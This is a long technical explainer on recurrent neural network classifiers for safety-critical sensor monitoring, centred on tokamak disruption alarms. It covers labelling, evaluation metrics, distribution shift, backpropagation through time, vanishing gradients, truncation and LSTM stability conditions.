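# Recurrent neural networks that classify sensor signals in safety-critical control: what their generalisation depends on and how they are validated

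## From sensor signals to a control decision

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequential data. It takes in one set of measurements at each time step and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next step. This list contains everything the network retains from earlier steps. A recurrent classifier also outputs, at every step, a score for each state the monitored system might be in, such as healthy, faulty or about to fail. Engineers apply these classifiers to machines, power grids and patients, and in some uses a controller or protection system acts on the scores without human review. A wrong score can then damage equipment or injure someone, so the people deploying the system need a reason to expect wrong scores to be rare before they switch it on.

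The disruption alarm of a fusion reactor is a well-documented case. A tokamak is a ring-shaped reactor in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Occasionally the plasma becomes unstable and the confinement collapses, an event called a disruption. The plasma loses its heat in about a millisecond, its electric current dies away over the next few to several hundred milliseconds, and the heat and magnetic forces can damage key components beyond repair. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, could withstand only a few disruptions. With enough warning, a protection system can fire a large quantity of gas or shattered frozen pellets into the plasma. This also ends the run, but the energy leaves as radiation and there is much less damage.

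### One alarm, step by step

Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019), in *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, built such an alarm from the archives of two tokamaks, DIII-D in the United States and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England. A single run of a tokamak, called a "shot", lasts roughly 1 to 40 seconds. During a shot, instruments record the plasma current, density, radiated power and other quantities, some every hundredth of a millisecond and some only ten times a second. The team resampled all of them to one reading per millisecond, using the last value known at that moment. A live system can't use future readings, so the training data must not include them either. Some archived signals did include them, because the laboratory had smoothed the signals with an average about 20 ms wide, centred on each moment. The team shifted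 those signals later in time, which made them slightly out of date.

The team then scaled the signals, because the raw values range from about 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁹ and a network learns badly from inputs that differ so much in size. For each signal, they computed the standard deviation within every shot, took the median over all shots, and divided the signal by that median. Using the median keeps a few shots with extreme readings from distorting the scale, but it doesn't protect against bookkeeping errors. Around shot 156,000, the DIII-D database switched the input power from megawatts to kilowatts. The analysis did not correct for this, so the network received input power values close to zero for all earlier shots.

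Every millisecond, the network takes in the scaled measurements and its hidden state from the millisecond before. Its recurrent part is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard design whose equations are in the next section. The network outputs a new hidden state and a single score for how close the plasma is to disrupting. If the score crosses a preset threshold, the system raises the alarm, which triggers the gas injection. The guidance for ITER at the time was that this must happen at least 30 ms before the disruption. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) uses 40 ms.

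Kates-Harbeck and colleagues tested their alarm only on archived shots. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs live on a Chinese tokamak. Its network is convolutional, not recurrent, but the rest of the chain is the same. Eight signals arrive every millisecond, the network takes 0.2 to 0.3 ms to process them, and the whole path from sensor to command takes about 1 ms. The gas valve opens fully within another 0.5 ms, and in one test shot the plasma began to lose its heat about 5 ms after the trigger. The main difficulty is recognising the danger 15 ms ahead, the warning this machine needs, rather than computing fast enough. Over 160 live shots, the system caught 42 disruptions in time, missed 9, and raised 18 false alarms in the 109 shots that would not have disrupted.

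The threshold has to be fixed in advance, which is difficult to do reliably. Koshizuka and Yaguchi treat the predictor and the alarm rule as two separate modules. They set the threshold on held-back shots, aiming for alarms on about 1% of harmless shots, and trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed. They scored the alarms by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of disruptions caught in time and the share of alarms that were useful. On DIII-D the three runs scored 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613, although the ranking of shots by risk varied far less between runs. Part of the variation in F1 arose because fewer than 1,200 shots were available for setting the threshold. A user who trained the model only once would not have seen this variation.

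### Data, labels and errors

A trace is one continuous recording from one or more sensors. In the tokamak, a trace contains the signals of one shot. A window is a fixed-length piece cut from a trace and given to the classifier as one example. On EXL-50U, each window is 20 ms long and a new one starts every 5 ms, so consecutive windows overlap by 15 ms.

Someone has to choose the label, which is the answer the network should learn to give for a window or a time step. A shot either disrupts or doesn't, but training requires a label for every millisecond, and several seconds before a disruption there may be nothing to detect yet. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues label a time step 1 if the disruption is less than a set time away and 0 otherwise. On JET, about 10 seconds worked best. When Koshizuka and Yaguchi labelled the whole of every disruptive shot as dangerous, the median successful alarm came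 more than a second early on two of their three tokamaks, but similar early rises in the score caused false alarms in harmless shots. Labels that climb gradually from 0 to 1 as the disruption approaches did better than an abrupt switch on all three machines (an F1 of 0.384 on DIII-D, against 0.132 for the better of two abrupt versions).

Developers divide the data into three parts. They fit the network's weights on the training set and use the validation set to compare versions and decide when to stop training. They should use the test set only to estimate how well the finished classifier will perform on new data.

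A missed alarm is a dangerous event that the system did not flag in time, so an alarm 10 ms before a disruption counts as a miss if the gas needs 30 ms to take effect. A false alarm is one raised without such an event. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, plotted for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

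AUC does not show how many alarms will be false when the dangerous event is rare. If 100 of 10,000 shots disrupt, a threshold that catches 90% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5% produces 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The AUC would be the same if half of all shots disrupted, but most alarms would then be correct. Koshizuka and Yaguchi therefore also count false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation.

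Many classifiers choose between more than two states, and then precision is a common measure: of all the times the classifier named a class, the share in which it was right. Macro-averaged precision takes this share for each class separately and averages the results with equal weight. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, use it for an LSTM that works out from a smartphone's magnetic sensor which stretch of a mine gallery the user is walking through. With K classes, and TP and FP as the numbers of right and wrong predictions of class k,

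$$P_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{TP_k}{TP_k+FP_k},$$

where a class that the model never predicts contributes zero. The reason for the equal weights is easiest to see with invented numbers. Take 1,000 windows from a pump, 940 of them healthy, 40 with a worn bearing and 20 with a leak. A classifier that always answers "healthy" is right 94% of the time, but its macro-averaged precision is 0.94/3, or 0.31, slightly worse than the 1/3 that uniform guessing would get. Precision doesn't count misses directly, however. A classifier that flags only two of the 40 worn bearings, both correctly, gets a perfect 1 for that class.

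An operating condition is the circumstances behind a recording: load, speed, the individual machine, the sensor device, the user and the state of wear. JET's operating condition changed when its engineers replaced the carbon inner wall with a beryllium one. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data in operation. Platte and colleagues follow the usual taxonomy of three kinds. In covariate shift, the readings change but keep their meaning, as when a new phone has a noisier sensor. In prior probability shift, the classes become more or less frequent, as when an ageing machine fails more often. Concept shift is worse, because the same reading comes to mean something else.

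### Other uses, and why the network is recurrent

The same chain of sensor, score and action turns up in quite different places:

- Chest compressions corrupt the heart signal from which a defibrillator decides whether to advise a shock, and *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (2026) presents a recurrent network that cleans it first; without cleaning, one commercial algorithm's detection of ventricular fibrillation fell from 100% to about 72%.
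- In *Enhancing Gait Symmetry via Intact Limb Kinematic Mapping Control* (2025), a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) turns motion data from a person's intact leg into commands for a powered hip prosthesis, though it outputs movements and not classes.
- Grid operators can classify a power network as stable or unstable after a fault from synchronised measurements, and *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) lists GRU and LSTM classifiers among the methods for it.
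- Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, detect faults in the electric valve actuators of a simulated rocket engine from 14 signals.

Basora and colleagues, like many others, used no recurrence. A convolutional network slides short filters along a window. A transformer compares the time steps in a window with one another. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, often working on features such as averages and slopes. All of these need recent samples in memory, and they must store more when the relevant history is longer. A recurrent classifier stores only a fixed-size hidden state and makes one small update to it when each sample arrives.

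Kızılateş (2026), in *From Compression to Deployment*, ran a recurrent network with a hidden state of 16 numbers on an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist board with 2 kilobytes of working memory, to recognise whether the wearer of an accelerometer is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. The weights take up 566 bytes, and the network uses about 300 bytes of working memory. Each update takes 9.21 ms, which fits within the 20 ms between samples. After each reset, however, the hidden state needs time to fill. The prediction took a median of 74 samples, or about 1.5 seconds, to settle, and 2.5 seconds in the worst case. That delay is acceptable in a step counter, but it would leave a protection system unreliable just after a restart.

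The hidden state can also retain information about slow changes. In one JET shot, the radiated power from the plasma core rose gradually for about a second before the disruption. The LSTM of Kates-Harbeck and colleagues detected it, but boosted trees using the last 32 ms did not, probably because the rise is barely visible over so short a period. Researchers still disagree about how much history a disruption alarm needs. Spangher, Rea and Zhu report in *Developing and Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Disruption Prediction* that some think 200 ms is enough, in which case a model with a window that long would lose nothing, while others think control errors near the start of a shot can affect its end.

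Recurrent networks have mostly been the less accurate option in recent comparisons. *Rethinking Temporal Models for TinyML* (Saha, 2026) compared an LSTM with a convolutional network on five datasets and found the convolutional network six percentage points more accurate on average. Nearly all of that gap came from two datasets of heart recordings; on the three activity-recognition datasets, the difference was about a point or less. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, which small chips often require, lowered the LSTM's accuracy by about another four points and barely affected the convolutional network's. The LSTM also took 2,038 ms per decision, against 27.6 ms for the convolutional network, but the test reran three LSTM layers over a whole window every time. Spread over a window of about a hundred samples, the LSTM's time is roughly 20 ms per update, which is tight but not unreasonable at 50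 samples a second.

Other models also outperformed LSTMs on other tasks. In *Energy and Latency First*, Bothe, Saffar and Varshney (2026) predicted when a mobile phone will have to switch to another transmitter, a decision due every 40 ms. Boosted trees reached an F1 of 0.974, a convolutional network 0.914, a transformer 0.870 and an LSTM 0.785. The LSTM was the fastest of the three standard neural networks at 0.65 ms, but the trees were faster still. The windows held only eight time steps, so a long memory was of little use. In *Comparison of Neural Network Structures for Identifying Shockable Rhythm During Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested networks that give shock advice during chest compressions. A simple convolutional network reached an AUC of 0.867 and an LSTM 0.772. An LSTM that processes the signal in both directions reached 0.829, but it has to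 wait for the end of the window. Zhou and colleagues also tried an LSTM for EXL-50U and chose the convolutional network.

The case for a recurrent classifier now rests much more on memory and computation per sample, and sometimes on slow signals, than on accuracy. It is strong for a battery-powered sensor but rather weak for a tokamak with a server beside it. Even so, Koshizuka and Yaguchi's 2026 tokamak predictor runs a GRU over the whole shot so far, alongside a second branch that handles the most recent samples directly.

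### Trust outside the training conditions

None of these comparisons shows whether a classifier will work in the conditions where it will be used. ITER is the extreme case. It cannot tolerate the disruptions that would supply its training data, so its first alarm will have to be trained largely on data from other machines, and every method Kates-Harbeck and colleagues tested lost some accuracy when moved to a different machine. Smaller changes in conditions are common. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled shots from different periods of EXL-50U and tested on a random fifth at a time, 7.2% of harmless shots raised a false alarm. In live operation on later shots, 16.5% did. Changed conditions may not explain the whole increase, but Zhou and colleagues point out that shuffling makes training and test shots more alike. Spangher and colleagues say a commercial reactor would need to catch more than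 95% of disruptions, and that rate will have to hold for plasmas nobody has yet produced. It remains to be settled what would justify trusting a classifier in conditions it was not trained on.

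## How backpropagation through time trains the classifier

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on labelled traces, measures how wrong the scores are, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands of times. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so changing one weight alters every later hidden state, which makes the right direction harder to find. The standard method for finding it is backpropagation through time (BPTT). Its limits matter for safety because they partly determine which early warning signs a classifier can learn to use.

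### Three kinds of update

The simple recurrent network computes its hidden state $h_t$ and its score $p_t$ as

$$h_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b),\qquad p_t=\sigma(v^\top h_t+d).$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of scaled sensor readings at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, which is usually all zeros at the first step. The matrix $W$ holds the weights on the readings, $U$ holds the weights on the previous state, and $b$ is a list of constants called biases. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The output weights $v$ and the bias $d$ turn the state into one number, which the logistic function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps to a score between 0 and 1.

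This network overwrites its whole state at every step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM, in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), to hold on to a value for longer. It carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside $h_t$. In its usual modern form,

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t&=\sigma(W_ix_t+U_ih_{t-1}+b_i), & f_t&=\sigma(W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f),\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_ox_t+U_oh_{t-1}+b_o), & g_t&=\tanh(W_gx_t+U_gh_{t-1}+b_g),\\
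c_t&=i_t\odot g_t+f_t\odot c_{t-1}, & h_t&=\tanh(c_t)\odot o_t,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $g_t$ is the new content on offer. The other three are gates, with entries between 0 and 1: the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ how much old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. With $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, a stored value passes through almost unchanged.

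The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate; researchers added one later so that the network could clear its memory during a long stream. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) removed or altered one part of the design at a time, across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard version, and the forget gate and the tanh on the output mattered most.

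The GRU has two gates and no separate cell:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t&=\sigma(W_zx_t+U_zh_{t-1}+b_z),\qquad r_t=\sigma(W_rx_t+U_rh_{t-1}+b_r),\\
\tilde h_t&=\tanh\big(Wx_t+U(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+b\big),\qquad h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ sets how far the state moves towards that candidate. The update gate therefore controls both how much old content a GRU keeps and how much new content it adds, whereas an LSTM uses a separate gate for each.

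These networks can be very small. With 8 sensors and 32 LSTM units, each of the four blocks needs 32 × 8 weights on the readings, 32 × 32 on the previous state and 32 biases:

$$4\,(32\cdot 8+32\cdot 32+32)+(32+1)=5{,}248+33=5{,}281,$$

where the last 33 belong to a single output. A GRU of the same size has 3,969 parameters and a simple network 1,345. Published counts for one architecture can differ slightly. The layer described in PyTorch's *LSTM*, the documentation of a popular software library, has two bias vectors per gate, which brings the total to 5,409. The second is there only for compatibility with a lower-level library, according to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.rnn*.

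### From the loss back to an early reading

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a yes-or-no label $y_t$ the usual choice is binary cross-entropy,

$$\ell_t=-\big[y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big],$$

which is small when the score is near the label and grows without limit as the network becomes confidently wrong. If each window has one label, the total loss $L$ is just $\ell_T$, the loss at the last step. If every time step has a label, $L$ is the sum of all the $\ell_t$.

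To apply BPTT, write out the update once per time step, in order. This "unrolled" network is an ordinary layered network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer, so the chain rule of calculus applies. Let $\delta_t=\partial L/\partial h_t$ be the sensitivity of the total loss to the hidden state at step $t$. The state $h_t$ affects the loss at its own step, and it affects all later losses through $h_{t+1}$. Hence

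$$\delta_t=\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t}+\delta_{t+1}J_{t+1},\qquad J_{t+1}=\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}=\mathrm{diag}(1-h_{t+1}^2)\,U.$$

The matrix $J_{t+1}$ is a Jacobian. Each of its entries is the rate at which one entry of the new state changes with one entry of the old state. Its second expression holds for the simple network, where $1-h^2$ is the slope of tanh. The program runs forward through the trace and stores the states, then computes the $\delta_t$ from the last step to the first. If there is a loss only at the end, the first term is zero except at step $T$.

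The gradient for a recurrent weight $\theta$ adds up its direct effect at every step, $\partial L/\partial\theta=\sum_t\delta_t\,\partial^+h_t/\partial\theta$, where $\partial^+$ means that the previous state is held constant. The program then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, the learning rate, from the weight. Repeating the backward formula from step $T$ to an earlier step $k$ links the final loss to the reading at $k$:

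$$\frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial x_k}=\frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial h_T}\;J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\;\frac{\partial^+h_k}{\partial x_k}.$$

There is one Jacobian for every step between the reading and the loss.

A network with one sensor, one hidden unit and three time steps is small enough to work through by hand. Let the hidden state be $h_t=\tanh(wh_{t-1}+ux_t)$ and the predicted probability of label 1 be $p=\sigma(vh_3)$, with $w=0.8$, $u=1$ and $v=1$. The sensor readings $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are 1, 0, 0, a brief spike, and the label at the end is 1.

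| Step | Reading $x_t$ | State $h_t$ | Slope $1-h_t^2$ | Sensitivity $\delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | −0.150 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.544 | 0.704 | −0.266 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.409 | 0.832 | −0.399 |

The final score is 0.601 and the loss is 0.509. For cross-entropy after a logistic function, the sensitivity of the loss to the last state is $(p-y)v$, or −0.399. Going back one step multiplies this by $0.8\times0.832=0.666$, and going back another multiplies it by $0.8\times0.704=0.564$. The gradient for $w$ is the sum of −0.1806 from step 3 and −0.1426 from step 2, which is −0.3231. Step 1 adds nothing because the state before it was zero. The gradient for $u$ is −0.0629 and comes entirely from step 1, the only step with a non-zero reading. Both gradients are negative, so gradient descent increases both weights. One update of all three weights with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the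 score from 0.601 to 0.643.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

In this example, the error signal shrank to 38% of its original size over two steps back. Over 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ of its original size, so it vanishes, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by $1.1^{50}\approx117$, so it explodes.

In a real network the factors are matrices, which can shrink a signal in one direction and stretch it in another. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that if $U$ shortens every vector, long-range contributions must shrink exponentially, because the slope of tanh is at most 1. Gradients can explode only if $U$ lengthens some vectors, and even then they may not. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014)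 reports that gradients vanish most of the time and explode rarely, but with severe effects.

Exploding gradients are easier to notice than vanishing ones because they make the weights jump and the loss shoot up. The gradient is a sum over all time lags, and when the long-range terms are thousands of times smaller than the short-range ones, training follows the short-range ones. A disruption alarm may therefore learn the violent signs in the last few milliseconds very well and never learn the slow drift before them. Inspecting the gradients does not settle whether the drift was useful. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that a near-zero gradient from an early input may mean that the input is irrelevant, or only that the network has not learned to use it.

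**Gradient clipping** limits exploding gradients. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the program replaces it with $\tau g/\lVert g\rVert$, which has the same direction and length $\tau$. Chung and colleagues set the threshold at 1, so a gradient of length 117 would shrink to 1. Clipping does not restore long-range terms that have already vanished. Pascanu and colleagues showed this with a task in which a simple network had to identify the order of two symbols, one near the start of a sequence and one near the middle. Training failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, with or without clipping. They then added a penalty for any change in the length of the error signal as it travels back, and the network solved the task every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. The penalty makes explosions more likely, so training still needs clipping.

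Gating in an LSTM gives the error a direct path from $c_t$ back to $c_{t-1}$, along which each step multiplies it only by the forget gate $f_t$. In the 1997 design this factor was fixed at 1, and the network could learn across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The forget gate lets the network discard old content, but the error can then shrink along this path. If a warning sign lies one second back and the network takes a step every millisecond, a forget gate averaging 0.999 leaves 37% of the signal on this path, while one averaging 0.99 leaves 0.004%. The network therefore has to learn to keep the gate very close to 1. The GRU has a similar path with the factor $1-z_t$. Both designs also have indirect paths through the $U$ matrices, so gradients can still explode and clipping is still useful.

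Gating helps in practice. On raw audio cut into sequences of 500 samples, Chung and colleagues measured a test loss of 6.44 for a simple network, 3.59 for a GRU and 2.70 for an LSTM with about the same number of parameters. The GRU did best on three of their four music datasets, but all three networks performed similarly. Sensor traces with slow precursors are probably more like the audio, although they did not test this.

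**Initialisation** sets the weights and biases from which training starts. PyTorch draws each one uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ hidden units, which is ±0.18 for 32 units. Forget gates therefore start near 0.5, and after 50 steps almost none of the gradient remains on the direct path. Keras adds 1 to the forget-gate bias by default, so the gate starts near 0.73. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, used a bias of 2, which starts it near 0.88. Even then, only about 0.2% of the gradient remains after 50 steps, so the network must still learn to retain information for that long, although the higher bias makes this easier.

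Keras also starts the recurrent weights as an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, but the slopes of tanh and of the gates still shrink the gradient. *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2019) describes a related problem in networks that replace tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With the usual random weights, one update can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 1.41. If the designer scales the weights down so that this maximum is exactly 1, the update shrinks vectors in most directions, so the gradients vanish exponentially with the length of the sequence.

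The scale of the inputs also matters, and *Machine Learning* (2025) recommends keeping them centred on zero with similar spreads. If a reading pushes a tanh unit's input to 5, the unit's slope falls to about 0.0002, which blocks nearly all the error at that step. Readings that are far too small also hinder training, because the gradient for a sensor's weight is proportional to the reading. The network could therefore learn almost nothing about input power from the DIII-D shots in which the change of units made that reading nearly zero.

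### Truncated backpropagation and distant precursors

Full BPTT stores every state in a trace and makes one update per pass. A ten-second shot at one step per millisecond unrolls into 10,000 layers. Most developers therefore use truncated BPTT, which cuts the trace into segments of $L$ steps and drops the term $\delta_{t+1}J_{t+1}$ at each boundary, so the error signal does not pass back into the previous segment. The hidden state normally still passes forward to the next segment.

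With fixed segments of $L$ steps, the gradient from a loss at the tenth step of a segment reaches back at most nine steps, even if $L$ is 256. *Backpropagation Through Time For Networks With Long-Term Dependencies* (2021) describes this limit for the early steps of a segment. On average the gradient reaches back only about $L/2$ steps, so developers who want the classifier to learn reliably from a precursor need segments considerably longer than the precursor's lead time, or segments that start at different places on each pass.

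If a truncation boundary falls between steps 1 and 2 of the three-step network, the gradient for $w$ stays at −0.3231, because the value of $h_1$ is still available, but the gradient for $u$ drops from −0.0629 to zero. Training can still improve how the network keeps and uses whatever the first step stored, but not how the network reads the spike. A warning sign beyond the truncation length may therefore still influence the score if the network stores it for some other reason, but training on that score does not teach the network to store it.

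Koshizuka and Yaguchi propagate the error back through 256 steps of 5 ms, or 1.28 seconds, while their GRU carries its state through shots of up to about 10 seconds. The 1.28 seconds is just long enough to cover the one-second rise in radiated power that the earlier JET network detected. At one step per millisecond, 256 steps would cover only a quarter of the rise. Training on separate windows is even more restrictive if the state is reset to zero for each one, because the network then receives no information from before the window.

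Truncation can also push a weight in the wrong direction. Tallec and Ollivier built a system with one adjustable parameter whose early effects on the output were positive and whose later, larger effects were negative. Although all the effects reached the output within 23 steps, truncated BPTT diverged with segments of 10 and 100 steps and converged only with 200. A lower learning rate would not have helped, because the estimated gradient had the wrong sign. Tallec and Ollivier corrected this by choosing the segment boundaries at random and scaling up the error signals that are not cut off, so that the gradient is right on average. Their method converged in all five runs with segments averaging about 16 steps, though its updates were noisier. On a text-prediction task the benefit was small (1.40 bits per character against 1.43).

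A fixed truncation length is safer when the gradients fade quickly. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) proves that the truncation error then falls geometrically with segment length, and uses an estimate of that error to adjust the length during training. But gradients also fade in a network that has failed to learn a long-range precursor. Truncation then does little harm, and using longer segments would barely help, because even the full gradient contains almost no signal from the precursor.

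### What the labels teach

Labelling a longer period before each disruption as positive can reduce the number of time steps through which the error must propagate. Suppose a brief spike appears two seconds before a disruption and the network takes a step every millisecond. If only the last 40 ms are labelled positive, the error must propagate back through nearly 2,000 steps to reach the spike. If the last 10 seconds are labelled positive, as in the best JET setting of Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, the step containing the spike already has the label 1, so the network can learn from the error at that step. But the longer period also includes stretches with no sign of danger, from which the network may learn accidental features of the shots that later disrupted.

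A very short horizon also has problems. Agarwal, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Using LSTM for the Prediction of Disruption in ADITYA Tokamak*, labelled each step 0 until the plasma current fell most steeply and 1 afterwards, so the labels included no warning time. The network classified about 95% of the steps in the test shots correctly, but it raised an alarm at a useful time in only 23 of the 36 shots. Ten alarms came 20 to 40 ms early, one came even earlier, and the network missed two disruptions. All 119 shots in the study ended in a disruption, mostly 30 to 40 ms after the start, so a network could have done fairly well by counting steps. Including harmless shots of similar length would have made that shortcut much less useful.

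Earlier warnings are harder to get right. In *Early Prediction of Current Quench Events in the ADITYA Tokamak* (2025), recall and accuracy fell for both an LSTM and a transformer as the warning time grew from 5 to 20 ms, and they fell faster for the LSTM. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues found that a model tuned for warnings 1,000 ms ahead did better further from the disruption, and one tuned for 30 ms did better close to it. One network may therefore not be the best choice for both early and late warnings.

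The boundary between negative and positive is a guess about when the danger began, and developers handle the doubtful period in different ways:

- *FusionMAE* (2025) labels data less than 50 ms before a disruption 1 and data more than 300 ms before it 0, and leaves out everything in between. The network gets no wrong labels there, but its scores in that period are also untrained, and every live disruption passes through it.
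- *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) starts the positive label where expert rules place the beginning of the unstable phase in each shot. This fits slow and fast disruptions better than one fixed horizon, as long as the rules are right.
- In *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018), a second network predicts the time remaining. Its training data include only disruptive shots, so its answer on a harmless shot has no training behind it, and the alarm also needs the probability from the first network.

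Koshizuka and Yaguchi's gradual label is 1 when the remaining time $R$ is below $h_{\min}$, 0 when it is above $h_{\max}$, and in between

$$q(R)=\frac{e^{-\gamma(R-h_{\min})}-e^{-\gamma(h_{\max}-h_{\min})}}{1-e^{-\gamma(h_{\max}-h_{\min})}},\qquad \gamma=0.025\text{ per ms}.$$

For example, with limits of 20 and 120 ms, the label is 0.31 at 60 ms before the disruption and 0.57 at 40 ms. Part of the benefit over an abrupt label comes from the longer range. On DIII-D, moving the abrupt switch from the lower limit to the upper limit of 120 ms gave about a quarter of the total gain in F1. The tests also showed that the labels should reach back at least as far as the warning time the protection system needs.

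Short horizons make positive steps scarce. If 14.5% of shots disrupt, as in the DIII-D database, each shot lasts 5 seconds and the last 40 ms are positive, only about one step in 860 has the label 1. A network that always gives a score near zero then has a low average loss. Class weighting counters this by multiplying the loss on positive steps by a factor $a$, which multiplies their gradients too. If the true probability of a positive label is $\pi$, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

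$$p^*=\frac{a\pi}{a\pi+1-\pi}.$$

With $a=861$, which gives the two classes equal total weight in this example, a true risk of 1% produces a score of 0.90. An operator who read that score as a 90% chance of disruption would greatly overestimate the risk. If a network could fit the true probabilities perfectly, the weighting would not change how it ranked the steps, and lowering the alarm threshold would have the same effect as the weighting. Real networks cannot fit them perfectly, so the weight also affects which errors training reduces most. A large weight on missed dangers makes the network fit the few disruptive shots more closely, including their peculiarities.

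## How memory and stability affect generalisation

A recurrent classifier may run for days in operation and reach hidden states that never occurred in training. How much harm this does depends largely on how quickly the network forgets earlier inputs. A network that forgets inputs within a second is unaffected by older disturbances, but it also can't use a warning sign from two seconds ago.

### The contraction factor

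Suppose two copies of the simple network receive the same readings but start from different hidden states, $h$ and $h'$. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so tanh cannot increase the difference between two numbers, and one update gives

$$\lVert h_t-h'_t\rVert\le\lVert U(h_{t-1}-h'_{t-1})\rVert\le\lVert U\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1}-h'_{t-1}\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert U\rVert$, the spectral norm of the recurrent weights, is the largest factor by which $U$ can lengthen a vector. The contraction factor $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which one update can multiply the difference between two hidden states, so in this network it is at most $\lVert U\rVert$. After $k$ updates,

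$$\lVert h_{t+k}-h'_{t+k}\rVert\le\lambda^k\,\lVert h_t-h'_t\rVert.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the two copies end up in the same state, whatever states they started in. With $\lambda=0.95$, less than 1% of the initial difference between their states remains after 90 steps. With $\lambda=0.999$, shrinking the difference that far can take about 4,600 steps.

Old readings fade in the same way. Changing one reading by $\varepsilon$ changes the hidden state by at most $\lVert W\rVert\varepsilon$ at that step, and this effect then shrinks by at least the factor $\lambda$ per step. If a badly calibrated sensor shifts every reading by $\varepsilon$, the effects add up to at most

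$$\lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots)=\frac{\lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}.$$

A small constant error can build up to 20 times its one-step effect for $\lambda=0.95$ and 1,000 times for $\lambda=0.999$, so a longer memory allows more error to accumulate. A short memory makes slow precursors hard to learn as well as to remember, because the product of Jacobians that carries the training signal back through time shrinks at least as fast as the memory fades.

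If $\lambda$ is above 1, small differences can grow. An example is a single unit with no input and the update $h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1})$. Starting from 0.01, its state roughly doubles at each of the first few steps and reaches 0.956 after ten. Starting from −0.01, it reaches −0.956. The state then keeps its sign indefinitely, so the unit could record that a valve failed to open at start-up an hour ago. No network with $\lambda$ below 1 can keep such a record indefinitely. But a noise spike could also set the unit, and the false record would then remain until something reset it.

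The contraction factor covers the worst case over all states. A network with $\lVert U\rVert$ above 1 may still forget its starting state on the readings it receives, because its units often operate where tanh is flat. In that case, only tests on real traces can show how fast it forgets.

### A stability condition for LSTMs

An LSTM has gates, so its recurrent weights alone do not determine how quickly it forgets. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, derived a condition on the weights that ensures input-to-state stability, a property from control theory. Let $s_k$ be the cell state and hidden state together after $k$ steps. The network is input-to-state stable if

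$$\lVert s_k\rVert\le\beta(\lVert s_0\rVert,k)+\gamma_u\big(\max_j\lVert x_j\rVert\big)+\gamma_b(\lVert b_g\rVert)$$

for every starting state and every permitted sequence of readings. The function $\beta$ falls to zero as $k$ grows, and $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_b$ are zero at zero and increase from there. In words, the influence of the starting state on this limit dies away, and what remains depends only on how large the readings and one set of biases are.

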